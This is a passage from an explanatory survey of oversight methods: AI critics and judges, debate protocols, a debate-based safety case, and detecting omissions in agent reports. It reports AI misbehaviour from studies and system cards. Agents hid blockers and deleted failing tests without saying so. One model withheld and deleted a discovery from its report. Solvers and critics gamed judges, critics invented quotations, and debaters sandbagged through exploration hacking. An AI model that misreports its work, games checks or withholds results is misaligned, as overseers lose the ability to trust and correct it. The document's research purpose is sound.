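In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at judging answers than at producing them, as the premise about checking predicts, but adding a critic didn't help in two of them. Elasky and colleagues conclude that for a critic to help, it must also be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the criticism instead of just summarizing it.

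The researchers measured checking by having Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the program on an input. The critic's scores below are calculated from the study's counts of the critic's right and wrong verdicts.

| Stronger model / judge | Macro-F1, judge with answer alone | Macro-F1, critic | Judge did its own check, answer alone | Judge did its own check, with one critique |
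|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 61% | 25% |

In the bottom two rows, the critic had little or nothing to teach the judge, and its presence made the judge check less.

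One programming problem shows the difference the critic made. It asked for a tree with n points whose branches have sizes adding up to s. The program rejected a request only if s was less than n, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. With three points, it would accept a total of 3 or 4, when the minimum is 5. The judge in the larger Qwen pairing approved the program after trying the sample inputs. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge built a new test that exposed the error.

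In the other, the gpt-oss critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when n = 0. The judge replied that the program handled this case separately, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. The program had no separate code for this case, and printed 4 instead of the right answer, 1.

The evidence for the first condition is stronger than the evidence for the second. Both conditions held in the three pairings where the judge improved, and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A judge who just copied a better critic would also improve, and in those three pairings the judge's score with a critique was within about three points of the critic's own, which is what copying would produce.

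### When the critic is wrong

A judge who checks criticisms should sometimes overrule a bad one. The forum post reports the judge's recall, the share of cases it identifies correctly, separately for questions on which the critic was right and wrong:

| Stronger model / judge | Judge's recall when the critic is right | Judge's recall when the critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
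| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

The largest fall is in the pairing that gained from the critic, where the judge appeared to check nearly everything. Elasky and colleagues suspect that this judge was "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view. The high checking rates don't rule this out, because they cover only correct verdicts. Some of the fall is probably due to question difficulty, since questions on which the critic fails are likely to be harder for the judge too. The critic and judge in every pairing also came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

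In most of their errors, the critics failed to object to a wrong answer. On code, they also invented flaws, usually by tracing the program incorrectly. In one case, the critic skipped a step that updated a counter, concluded that a correct program would print −1 instead of 3, and repeated its trace after the program's author had pointed out the missing step. A judge who can't run the program may find such a trace as convincing as a correct one.

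Telling the judge to check harder does not reliably help. The original prompt told judges to verify answers independently and to find a concrete failing input before rejecting an answer. On one problem, the answerer and the critic were both right that the program worked, but the judge reported a bug that the previous line of code already prevented. Removing several of these instructions raised the score of the larger Qwen pairing's judge from 0.66 to 0.75 on answers alone, but lowered the gpt-oss judge's score from 0.79 to 0.72.

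*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) recommends that a judge commit to its own answer before using the answer it has to assess. That works for a judge who can attempt the task, but a manager who cannot solve it could only record an opinion of the report before reading the criticism.

People can defer to a critic too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a person shown an answer with a persuasive explanation may always accept it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested what to show people instead. They built a model that checked facts with a search engine, and gave people the sentences it was least confident about. People working alone judged these sentences correctly 71% of the time, compared with 61% for the model.

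Showing people the model's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The benefit disappeared as people gained practice, so it may not last for a manager who reads reports every day. The initial benefit is still a good reason to show the manager the log line before the critic's opinion of it.

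### Testing the critic and the judge beforehand

Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring the critic's advantage over the judge on a small set of already marked answers, and using a critic only where it has one. For example, the manager who accepted 70 of 80 correct reports and 10 of 20 wrong ones had a macro-F1 of 0.69. If a critic judging the same 100 reports on its own approves 74 correct ones and 5 wrong ones, its macro-F1 is 0.83, and the manager could benefit from its criticisms. If it scores 0.69 or less, its criticisms will probably take up time without improving the manager's judgments.

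The manager then judges a new set of marked reports with the critic's comments attached. The engineer running the test records whether the manager accepts fewer wrong reports and whether the manager opens the evidence before deciding. The recall figures are a reason to include some false criticisms and some approvals of wrong reports among the comments. A manager who accepts these as readily as sound advice is only passing on the critic's verdict. Both stages need far more than 20 wrong reports to give reliable results.

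This test is based on five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues call the link between the critic's advantage and the gain a hypothesis. The puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, so it is hard to separate the critic's advantage from other differences in ability. All the tasks had answers that a program could grade, unlike a research plan or a legal argument. The test would also miss a critic that behaves well on graded examples and hides flaws later.

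The forum post adds three pairings on mathematics and reports gains over consultancy in two of them, bringing the total to five of eight pairings. One of those two gains was for gpt-oss, which had gained nothing on code. Its judge scored 0.682 under consultancy, 0.746 with a critique and rebuttals, and 0.750 with only the answer. The critic had only undone the harm of a one-sided defence, so the manager's test should compare a judge that has the critic's help with one that has only the answer.

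## Setting two models to argue before the judge

A judge who hears from only one critic has little protection when that critic is wrong. In debate, two models of equal ability defend their own answers and attack each other's before the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this mainly as a way to train models. If a model wins more often by telling the truth, training it to win should also train it to be honest.

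### How a debate works

In its simplest form, a debate has four steps:

1. Two agents see the same question.
2. Each agent states its answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and decides which agent won.

When one agent wins, the other loses. After training, developers can use the answers from step 2 without holding a debate each time.

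Irving and colleagues give the example of someone asking where to go on holiday. Agent A answers Alaska and agent B answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards B. Then A points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and B replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each agent chooses the argument it expects to hold up best, and an agent that switches to a new answer, such as Hawaii, loses. The debate stays short because the agents follow a single line of argument until they reach a point the judge can settle, leaving out other considerations such as the beaches.

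The same approach works on the coding agent's test report. One failed test is enough to refute "all 60 tests passed", so a critic can do that alone. A wrong total is harder to expose. Suppose agent A reports that 50 of the 60 tests passed, agent B answers that only 48 did, and B is right. Both accept that some tests failed, so showing the manager a failure proves nothing. Instead, A has to state how many tests passed in each half of the list. If A's total is wrong, at least one of those two numbers must be wrong as well, and B picks one to dispute. They keep splitting the disputed part until one test is left:

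| Disputed tests | Passes according to A | Passes according to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–60 | 50 | 48 |
| 31–60 | 24 | 22 |
| 31–45 | 12 | 10 |
| 39–45 | 6 | 4 |
| 39–42 | 3 | 2 |
| 41–42 | 2 | 1 |
| 41 | 1 | 0 |

The manager opens the log for test 41, sees that it failed, and decides for B. The manager only had to do some addition and read one line of the log. If A's total had been right, A could have given correct numbers at every step, and the last line would have shown that B was wrong. Sixty tests take at most six splits, and a million would take only twenty. Five random checks would be almost useless for telling 48 passes from 50.

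The manager needs to see a genuine log line at the end. Irving and colleagues note that two agents cannot usefully debate the result of a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### Why a liar should lose

Debate depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the example, A has to invent numbers that stay consistent at every split, while B only has to find one that is wrong. If the premise holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues consider it an empirical question whether the premise holds for any particular task.

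They also worked out how much an ideal debate could achieve. In this calculation, the judge is a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough definition of a practical program. What the judge can settle depends on the help it gets:

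- Alone, it can settle only questions that a practical program can answer. Computer scientists call this class P.
- With one model supplying evidence, it can also settle questions where a correct "yes" comes with a proof that is quick to check, a class called NP. In the 3-SAT puzzle, for example, the judge may be unable to find settings that satisfy every clause, but it can check settings that a model proposes.
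- With two models, it can settle questions that depend on whether a claim survives every possible reply. If H is the judge's verdict on question q, the answer is "yes" when there is a statement x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y.
- If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer could solve with a practical amount of memory, even if it needed an impractical amount of time.

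Counting prime numbers shows how large the last step is. There are 2^100 numbers with up to 100 binary digits, too many to check one by one. But if two agents disagree about how many are prime, they can halve the range about 100 times, as they did with the test list, until the judge has only one number to check.

The theorem assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never misapplies its own rule. Irving and colleagues therefore present it as an analogy. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) relaxed the assumption about computing power. They designed debates in which the agent arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward even when its computing time is limited. Their result still assumes a judge who follows the rules.

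In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two programs argued over which digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to a judge that could not see the rest. Given six random pixels, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name its digit in advance, which is a good reason to make both debaters state their answers before they argue.

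### When the judge cannot see the evidence

The first successful experiments with language were on reading comprehension, and they are now mainly of historical interest because their models are out of date. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as debaters to imitate future AI systems. Twelve of the 19 participants were members of New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and defended different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story and saw only the arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and could stop or accept a small penalty to continue. In the consultancy sessions, a single expert defended an answer that was wrong half the time.

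*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories, but GPT-4 Turbo did the arguing. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive. Each question in both studies had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Who argued and who judged | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
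|---|---|---|---|
| People argued, people judged (Michael and colleagues) | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Models argued, people judged (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models argued, models judged (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in all three rows. The human debates were also about a third shorter than the consultancies. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed a useful argument or quotation, so more skilled debaters might do better. Consultancy more often failed because the consultant withheld the relevant evidence from the judge. But when Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate did no better than consultancy.

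Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the debater arguing for the right answer more than it helped the opponent. With a lone consultant, judges became less accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. This supports the premise that lies are harder to defend, at least when there is someone to refute them. It also suggests that debate might remedy the problem Wen and colleagues studied, where rewarding a model for approval made its wrong answers more convincing.

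But these judges started with almost no information, and the debate gave them quotations from the story. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves, so some of the gain probably comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. A manager who can already read the logs would not get that part of the benefit.

### When the judge can see everything

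Kenton and colleagues tested this on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro arguing before weaker model judges. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate usually helped when the stronger models had an article that the judge could not see, but giving the judge the article helped more. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate improved GPT-3.5's answers, made no reliable difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro's, and made Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, less accurate. Three rounds of argument were no better than one, much as rebuttals added nothing to a single critique in the experiments on critics.

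They also tried letting a model choose the answer it defended, which is closer to how a real agent would behave. On the text questions with nothing hidden, it chose correctly 84% of the time. A judge who heard only from this model tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. When a second model argued the opposite, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. For the manager, debate would reduce wrong acceptances but also send back some honest reports.

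The models in that study are also old. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer ones. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and other models judged. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% before the debate to 90.4% after it. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that change could be due to chance. Three more proprietary models showed no reliable change. All three small open models became less accurate, especially Gemma-3-4B, which fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who plans to use a cheap model as the judge should first check that debates don't make its verdicts less accurate.

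### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and colleagues worried that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear. If a judge starts out convinced of something false, a debater arguing against it may never change their mind. Two studies tested this with human judges.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. Participants judged whether a factual claim was true, for example that home-made cloth masks block less than surgical masks. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or one copy that defended one side, and judged the claim again. Carro and colleagues (2026) also tested people, with 507 participants across several conditions. Each participant read one debate or held one consultancy session.

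| Judges | Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views on COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream views on COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views on COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical views on COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
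| Non-experts on little-known science (Carro and colleagues, 2026) | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Non-experts on little-known science (Carro and colleagues, 2026) | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points both for people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and for sceptics, so it did not simply confirm what people already thought. Rahman and colleagues emphasize debate's lead over consultancy, which was 15.2 points in the mainstream group and 4.7 points among sceptics. The lead among sceptics was too small to rule out chance, and the lead in the mainstream group was large mostly because consultancy lowered their accuracy. Across both groups, about half of the participants who started with the right answer abandoned it when a consultant argued for the wrong one.

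Carro and colleagues found a larger improvement, but it should be read more cautiously. Their debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing, and ten points below the consultancy group, so some of the rise may be a return to the average. Even after the debate, people were right only 57.6% of the time, which would not be good enough for approving software changes.

Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote among several judges might correct for individual bias. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining the verdicts of participants who had read the same kind of debate. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% with a simple majority, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy. Confidence was somewhat informative, since people who rated theirs at 85 or more out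 of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of judgements were that confident.

Rhetoric can also sway judges. In 121 of 196 responses reported in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided with a debater who used a biased argument.

### Defending a wrong answer is not always lying

In most of these experiments, the researchers assigned one debater the wrong answer and treated that debater as the liar, without checking whether it believed the answer was wrong. A model that has read the story probably recognizes that the answer is wrong, but a model assigned the wrong answer to a hard physics question may think the answer is correct and argue as sincerely as its opponent.

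Because the premise of debate is about lying, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, measured what four models believed before having them debate. They used questions without an agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each model every question five times, took its most common answer as its belief, and reworded the question to see whether the answer held. They kept only the 145 questions on which all four models were consistent. The models then debated in pairs, arguing both for and against their own beliefs, with a weaker model as the judge.

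All four models persuaded the judge more often when they defended what they believed. This is the most direct support so far for the idea that lying is a disadvantage in debate, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. The judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were arguing. If it already shared the debaters' beliefs, they would have won more often on that side without arguing any better. A separate comparison of individual arguments also suggests that the debaters did not argue better for what they believed. GPT-5-chat, without information about the debaters' beliefs, rated their arguments against those beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

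The study also tested what models do when they can choose a side. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to have this choice so that nobody would be forced to lie. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues told the model that the judge would disagree with it. The models then often defended the view they expected the judge to hold instead of their own, which they rarely did when they weren't told this. If both debaters did so, nobody would present the other side. A coding agent that expects its manager to want good news might likewise argue for that instead of what it believes.

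Because the questions had no right answers, the study could not measure whether the judge was correct. It shows that a model's beliefs can affect how well it argues, but not whether a judge can catch a model lying about a fact such as a test result.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the debate about the test count, B always knew which half contained a mistake. Suppose instead that A gives a 1,000-step argument that the change can never crash the program. B has seen similar changes cause crashes and correctly believes that A's conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong. But B can't tell which one, and neither can A. If B challenges a step at random, that step will probably be sound, and B will look like the liar.

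*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains this problem, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. Such an argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find without too much computation. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. In an ordinary debate, an agent loses if it can't point to a flaw in its opponent's argument, so a dishonest agent can use an obfuscated argument to force a draw. The premise fails here because the lie is easy to tell and nobody can refute it.

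Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. As Buhl and colleagues describe it, one model, the prover, breaks its conclusion into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true. The estimator can therefore express doubt without locating the flaw. In the crash example, it might give each of the 1,000 steps a 99.9% chance of being right. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that every step is right is

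0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37,

which is no basis for accepting the conclusion. The designers aim to set the rewards so that an obfuscated argument loses.

The protocol assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates do not change the outcome. The crash argument is unstable. If the estimator had given 99.99% instead of 99.9%, the result would have been about 0.90 and the conclusion would have looked quite safe. The protocol returns no answer to an unstable question, so the manager would avoid a false approval but get no help with the decision. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to show that the questions people care about are stable.

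The estimator may also need more computing power than the prover, though only polynomially more. The protocol doesn't stop the prover from changing the meaning of a word between claims. For example, the prover might count a frozen program as a crash in one step and not in another. A judge who saw only the last disputed step would miss the contradiction.

### From winning debates to an honest model

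Even a perfect protocol would only make honesty the best way to win. Developers would still have to show that training finds this strategy and that the model keeps to it at work. Buhl and colleagues lay out the whole argument as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. They imagine an agent slightly beyond human ability that does AI research inside a company and could sabotage it by reporting false results. The safety case makes four claims:

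1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game almost as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small once the agent is in use.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few wrong answers.

The first claim fails if the agent deliberately avoids some winning arguments during training, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might be able to make a good objection but deliberately never raise it. Training then can't reward it for raising the objection, and the debates look normal. Developers would need evidence that this isn't happening. Buhl and colleagues suggest several methods, such as training one debater further while keeping the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that it had not been withholding winning arguments.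 But they say nobody has a reliable method yet, and they call this a major gap.

The second claim depends on preventing obfuscated arguments, on the stability assumption, and on the people who settle the final disputed points. Their random mistakes should average out over many debates, but a bias they share would consistently reward the same wrong answers. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the safety case to secure, and the modest accuracy of human judges in experiments so far supports this. Some true conclusions may also be hard to defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project will fail.

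*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides some evidence on both claims. The researchers trained a model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions, with a smaller model as the judge. When they trained it without the critic, the solver learned to add text that imitated the judge, eventually in nearly every solution. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver reached a slightly higher peak accuracy (74.7% compared with 72.6%) and stayed near it.

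The critic learned to exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, and the researchers think such exploitation happens by default unless developers restrict the debaters. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the weakened judge more accurate, as expected from the premise about refuting lies, even though the replies were also full of capital letters and accusations. The study measured only whether final answers were correct, so it does not show whether debate training reduces deception.

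For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues propose continuing the debates and the training while the agent works, so that any new bad behaviour loses reward. The fourth claim limits where this is acceptable. They place the agent in an isolated data centre that developers reset after each job, so that a few wrong answers can't add up to a disaster. The manager could rely on a similar argument if a bad change is easy to undo the next day. But if one false report could release something that nobody can take back, even a very low error rate would be too high.

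The case fails if any step in it fails, and Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone could make a strong version of it today. Ruling out exploration hacking looks like the weakest step, because debate results alone cannot reveal whether it is happening. Relying on human judges looks like the next weakest, since no protocol can correct a mistake all the judges share.

The safety case also defines honesty as giving correct answers. By that standard, a coding agent is dishonest if it gives a wrong answer because it misread its log, and honest if it says something true that it believes is false. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that asking debaters whether a research report contains untrue claims might not catch a report that is true but subtly misleading.

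## Checking what an answer leaves out

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The safety report for the release, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), calls the behaviour "blocker deception".

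A reader might find nothing false in such a report. If one file was missing and the agent based its analysis on the others, everything it wrote about them could be correct. To notice the gap, the reader would have to know that there should have been another file.

### Why there is no sentence to check

A manager can test a false claim directly, but to find an omission, they have to search everything the agent did. Suppose the agent's report has ten sentences and the record of its work has 2,000 entries, one of which shows it deleting a test. The manager could check all ten sentences and find nothing wrong. If they also read 100 entries at random, they would have only a 5% chance of finding the deletion.

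Most of the other entries don't matter, and a report that included them all would be as long as the record. An omission is a problem only if the missing fact would change the manager's conclusion. If D(R) is the decision the manager reaches after reading report R, then leaving out a true fact f matters when

D(R) ≠ D(R + f).

The manager can't apply this test without already knowing f, so any help has to start by suggesting what f might be.

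An agent can also make the omission hard for the manager to discover through questions. Suppose it deletes the 12 failing tests, runs the rest and reports "48 tests ran and all of them passed". The report is true and matches the latest test log. If the manager asks "did any tests fail in the final run?", the agent can truthfully answer no. To discover the deletion, the manager would have to remember that there used to be 60 tests, or compare the old and new versions of the test files.

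Benchmarks have the same difficulty. All 50 that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for fabrication, but only nine test for omission, because someone first has to specify what the answer should include. For a question about whether a medicine works, that might mean agreeing on which side effects an honest answer must mention. Shi and colleagues suggest extending existing benchmarks so that questions that now check a factual claim also check whether the model gave the other relevant facts and admitted any uncertainty. This would avoid having to write new questions, but people would still have to agree on which facts are relevant.

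Shi and colleagues also sort omissions by the subject of the missing information. Applied to the coding agent, their categories include:

| Subject | What the agent might leave out | Where the manager could look |
|---|---|---|
| The work | 12 tests failed | The test log |
| The agent's certainty | It guessed what an error message meant | Its written reasoning, if it mentioned the guess |
| The agent's reasoning | It rejected a safer design to save time | Its written reasoning, if it mentioned the alternative |
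| The agent's sources | It copied code from another project | A comparison with published code |
| The agent's abilities | It could not open one of the files | The record of the tools it used |

Failed tests and unopened files usually leave a trace, but a guess may not. An agent acting strategically might also conceal its goals, which no test log would record.

### How often agents leave out a problem

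OpenAI had measured a similar omission two months earlier for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It gave models a task that would normally require a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often a model's final message didn't mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out about ten times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. In the November results, however, GPT-6.2 did worse than an earlier model, so a developer can't assume that an improvement in one model will carry over to the next.

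This matters, according to the system card, because a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise and may also be inclined to put finishing the task ahead of other safety concerns. OpenAI ran the search test without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage such behaviour, so omissions should be less common in those products than in the test.

But the tests could also make models look more forthcoming than they are. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being evaluated, and a model may report its problems more carefully when a task looks like a test than it would in real use. Mowshowitz (2026), commenting on these results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects evaluations to become more misleading over time.

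Records of ordinary work are less exposed to this problem. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to look for misconduct in about 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce, the research organization that ran the study. The model looked for "overselling", which includes declaring unfinished work complete, overstating certainty and concealing errors. It found severe cases in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions (about 86 of 4,788) and 0.1% of Transluce's own.

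In one session, a user asked the agent to update a set of tests. The agent removed a failing test and noted this in its reasoning, adding that most of the core functionality still worked. It then decided to write "a brief summary and mark the task as complete". In the summary, the agent said it had converted the tests but didn't mention the one it had removed. The reasoning Zhang quotes from this session contains no plan to deceive the user, so a monitor that looked only for such plans might have missed the omission.

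The 1.8% is a rate of severe overselling, which includes false statements as well as omissions. It leaves out milder cases, since Zhang counted a case as severe only if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. The figure still shows that coding agents sometimes mislead users about their work without a researcher setting up the situation.

An agent may also leave something out on purpose. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) told models that they were autonomous research agents and had made and verified a discovery that no human could make in a lifetime. In one version, the discovery was a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. The prompt also listed two or three other findings from the same field. The agent had to report its progress to an organization, and the prompt included a warning that these reports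 often leaked to the military, without ever calling the discovery dangerous.

GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of the runs, it deleted the result and didn't report the finding. Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely deleted the result, and always reported the deletion when they did.

GPT-5.6 may have been trying to prevent harm, and some people would approve of its choice. But the organization would have received a normal-looking report on the other findings and wrongly concluded there was nothing else to know. The organization could not have noticed the gap from its own knowledge, because the discovery was supposed to be beyond any human. The scenario is artificial, and its warning about leaks gave the model a reason to keep quiet that most deployed agents don't have.

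### Listing the facts first

One remedy is for the manager to decide what a complete report must contain before reading it. For a software change, the list might be:

1. How many tests were there before the change, and how many are there now?
2. How many tests ran, and how many failed?
3. Which files or tools were unavailable?
4. Which parts of the request are unfinished?

If an agent that has deleted 12 tests is asked directly how many it deleted, it must admit it, leave the answer blank or give a false number. The manager can see a blank and can check a false number against the old test files.

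The manager should write the list of questions before reading the report, because a fluent account of 48 passing tests makes it easy to forget about the other 12. If the agent wrote the list, it could leave out the questions that would reveal what it omitted from the report.

OpenAI's search test checks for one omission. The tester knows that the search tool is unavailable and only has to see whether the model mentions this in its final message. The formal checks that Zhou and colleagues applied to agents with broken tools worked the same way. In both cases, the researchers had created the problem themselves, so they knew what to look for. A manager who doesn't know that the search tool has failed has to ask a general question about unavailable tools and check the answer against a record.

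The Codex instructions show that simply asking an agent for better reports can help. They lower the average rate of omissions, but a manager reading a particular report still can't tell whether it is complete.

A list can also catch something that no record contains. Suppose the program crashes on an empty input, but the agent never tried one. Searching the log wouldn't reveal this, because the log has no entry for a test that nobody ran. An experienced engineer would put "what happens with an empty input?" on the list.

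A checklist of questions fails when nobody foresaw the problem. Most managers would not think to ask whether the agent had rejected a safer design, and nobody in Kezin's scenario could have asked about an unknown discovery. Longer lists cover more possibilities, but they take longer to work through and encourage people to tick boxes without looking. A team can add a question each time they find an omission the list missed, which at least prevents the same mistake from recurring.

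### Giving the critic the source

A critic that sees only the report has the same problem as the manager. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, the task is to summarize the setting of a story about a quiet king who does every job himself. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom. The criticism is that it should have mentioned the video game Minecraft, where the story is set. Nothing in the summary suggests this, so a critic could only find the problem by reading the story.

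Once a critic has pointed out the omission, the supervisor can confirm it from the story's last words, "Minecraft Steve", without reading the rest.

Labellers who saw the model's criticisms found the intended flaw in summaries that people had written to mislead about 50% more often than labellers working alone. This is good evidence that a critic with access to the source can help people resist a misleading summary, although the result doesn't separate omissions from other flaws. The labellers could also read the passage themselves, and most passages were short. A manager who can't read the logs would depend much more on the critic.

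A critic that looks for omissions can always find one, because every summary leaves something out. Saunders and colleagues made such criticisms more likely by requiring their critic to produce a criticism even when the answer was perfect. A supervisor could decide whether to ask for criticism by using the model's score for how likely the answer is to be flawed. The supervisor could then use the model's helpfulness ratings to discard trivial criticisms.

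Trivial criticisms are a bigger problem when serious omissions are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports leave out something important. A critic finds the missing fact in 16 of them, but also flags a trivial omission in 98 of the other 980 (10%). The manager then receives 114 warnings, of which only 16, or 14%, are worth acting on.

The formula for a material omission could be used to filter a critic's warnings. The critic writes the missing fact as a sentence, the manager adds it to the report, and the warning counts only if the decision changes. Saunders and colleagues tried something close to the first half of this process by having models rewrite their answers in response to criticism. In the Minecraft example, the new summary adds the name of the game. Larger models improved their summaries this way, but small ones did not.

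### How well models notice missing text

Models have had trouble noticing what is missing from a copy, even when they have the original. For *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed lines from poems, numbers from sequences and lines from software changes, then gave models the original and the shortened version and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had an F1 score of 69.6%, even though the documents averaged only about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words).

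The same models were good at finding a surprising sentence hidden in a long document. Fu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of its input. Attention finds relevant text by matching against what is present, and where text is missing there is nothing to match. Models did much better when the researchers put a placeholder in each gap, which supports this explanation.

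Claude 3.7 Sonnet is several generations old, and newer models may do much better. The manager doesn't need a language model to find exact deletions, because ordinary software can compare two versions of a file and list every deleted line. That comparison would have shown the test that the agent removed in Zhang's example.

A report on the work is harder to check because it may condense 2,000 entries into ten new sentences, so comparing it with the record line by line would mark almost everything as missing. The critic has to understand both and decide which differences matter. AbsenceBench doesn't measure this, so a model could score well on it and still be unable to do the manager's job. The placeholder result supports using a form with a space for each required fact, since a blank space acts as a placeholder.

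### Having an opponent look for the missing fact

In Michael and colleagues' consultancy sessions, judges could ask questions, but the consultant could still withhold evidence. A judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know that a decisive passage exists, and a dishonest consultant has no reason to mention it.

An opponent who has read the same material has a reason to point out what an answer leaves out. If the agent reports that "48 tests ran and all of them passed", its opponent wins by showing the manager the log entry where the agent deleted the other 12. The agent can then give the manager its case for ignoring the deletion, which is that those tests were out of date. The opponent can respond by showing that they covered a feature people still use.

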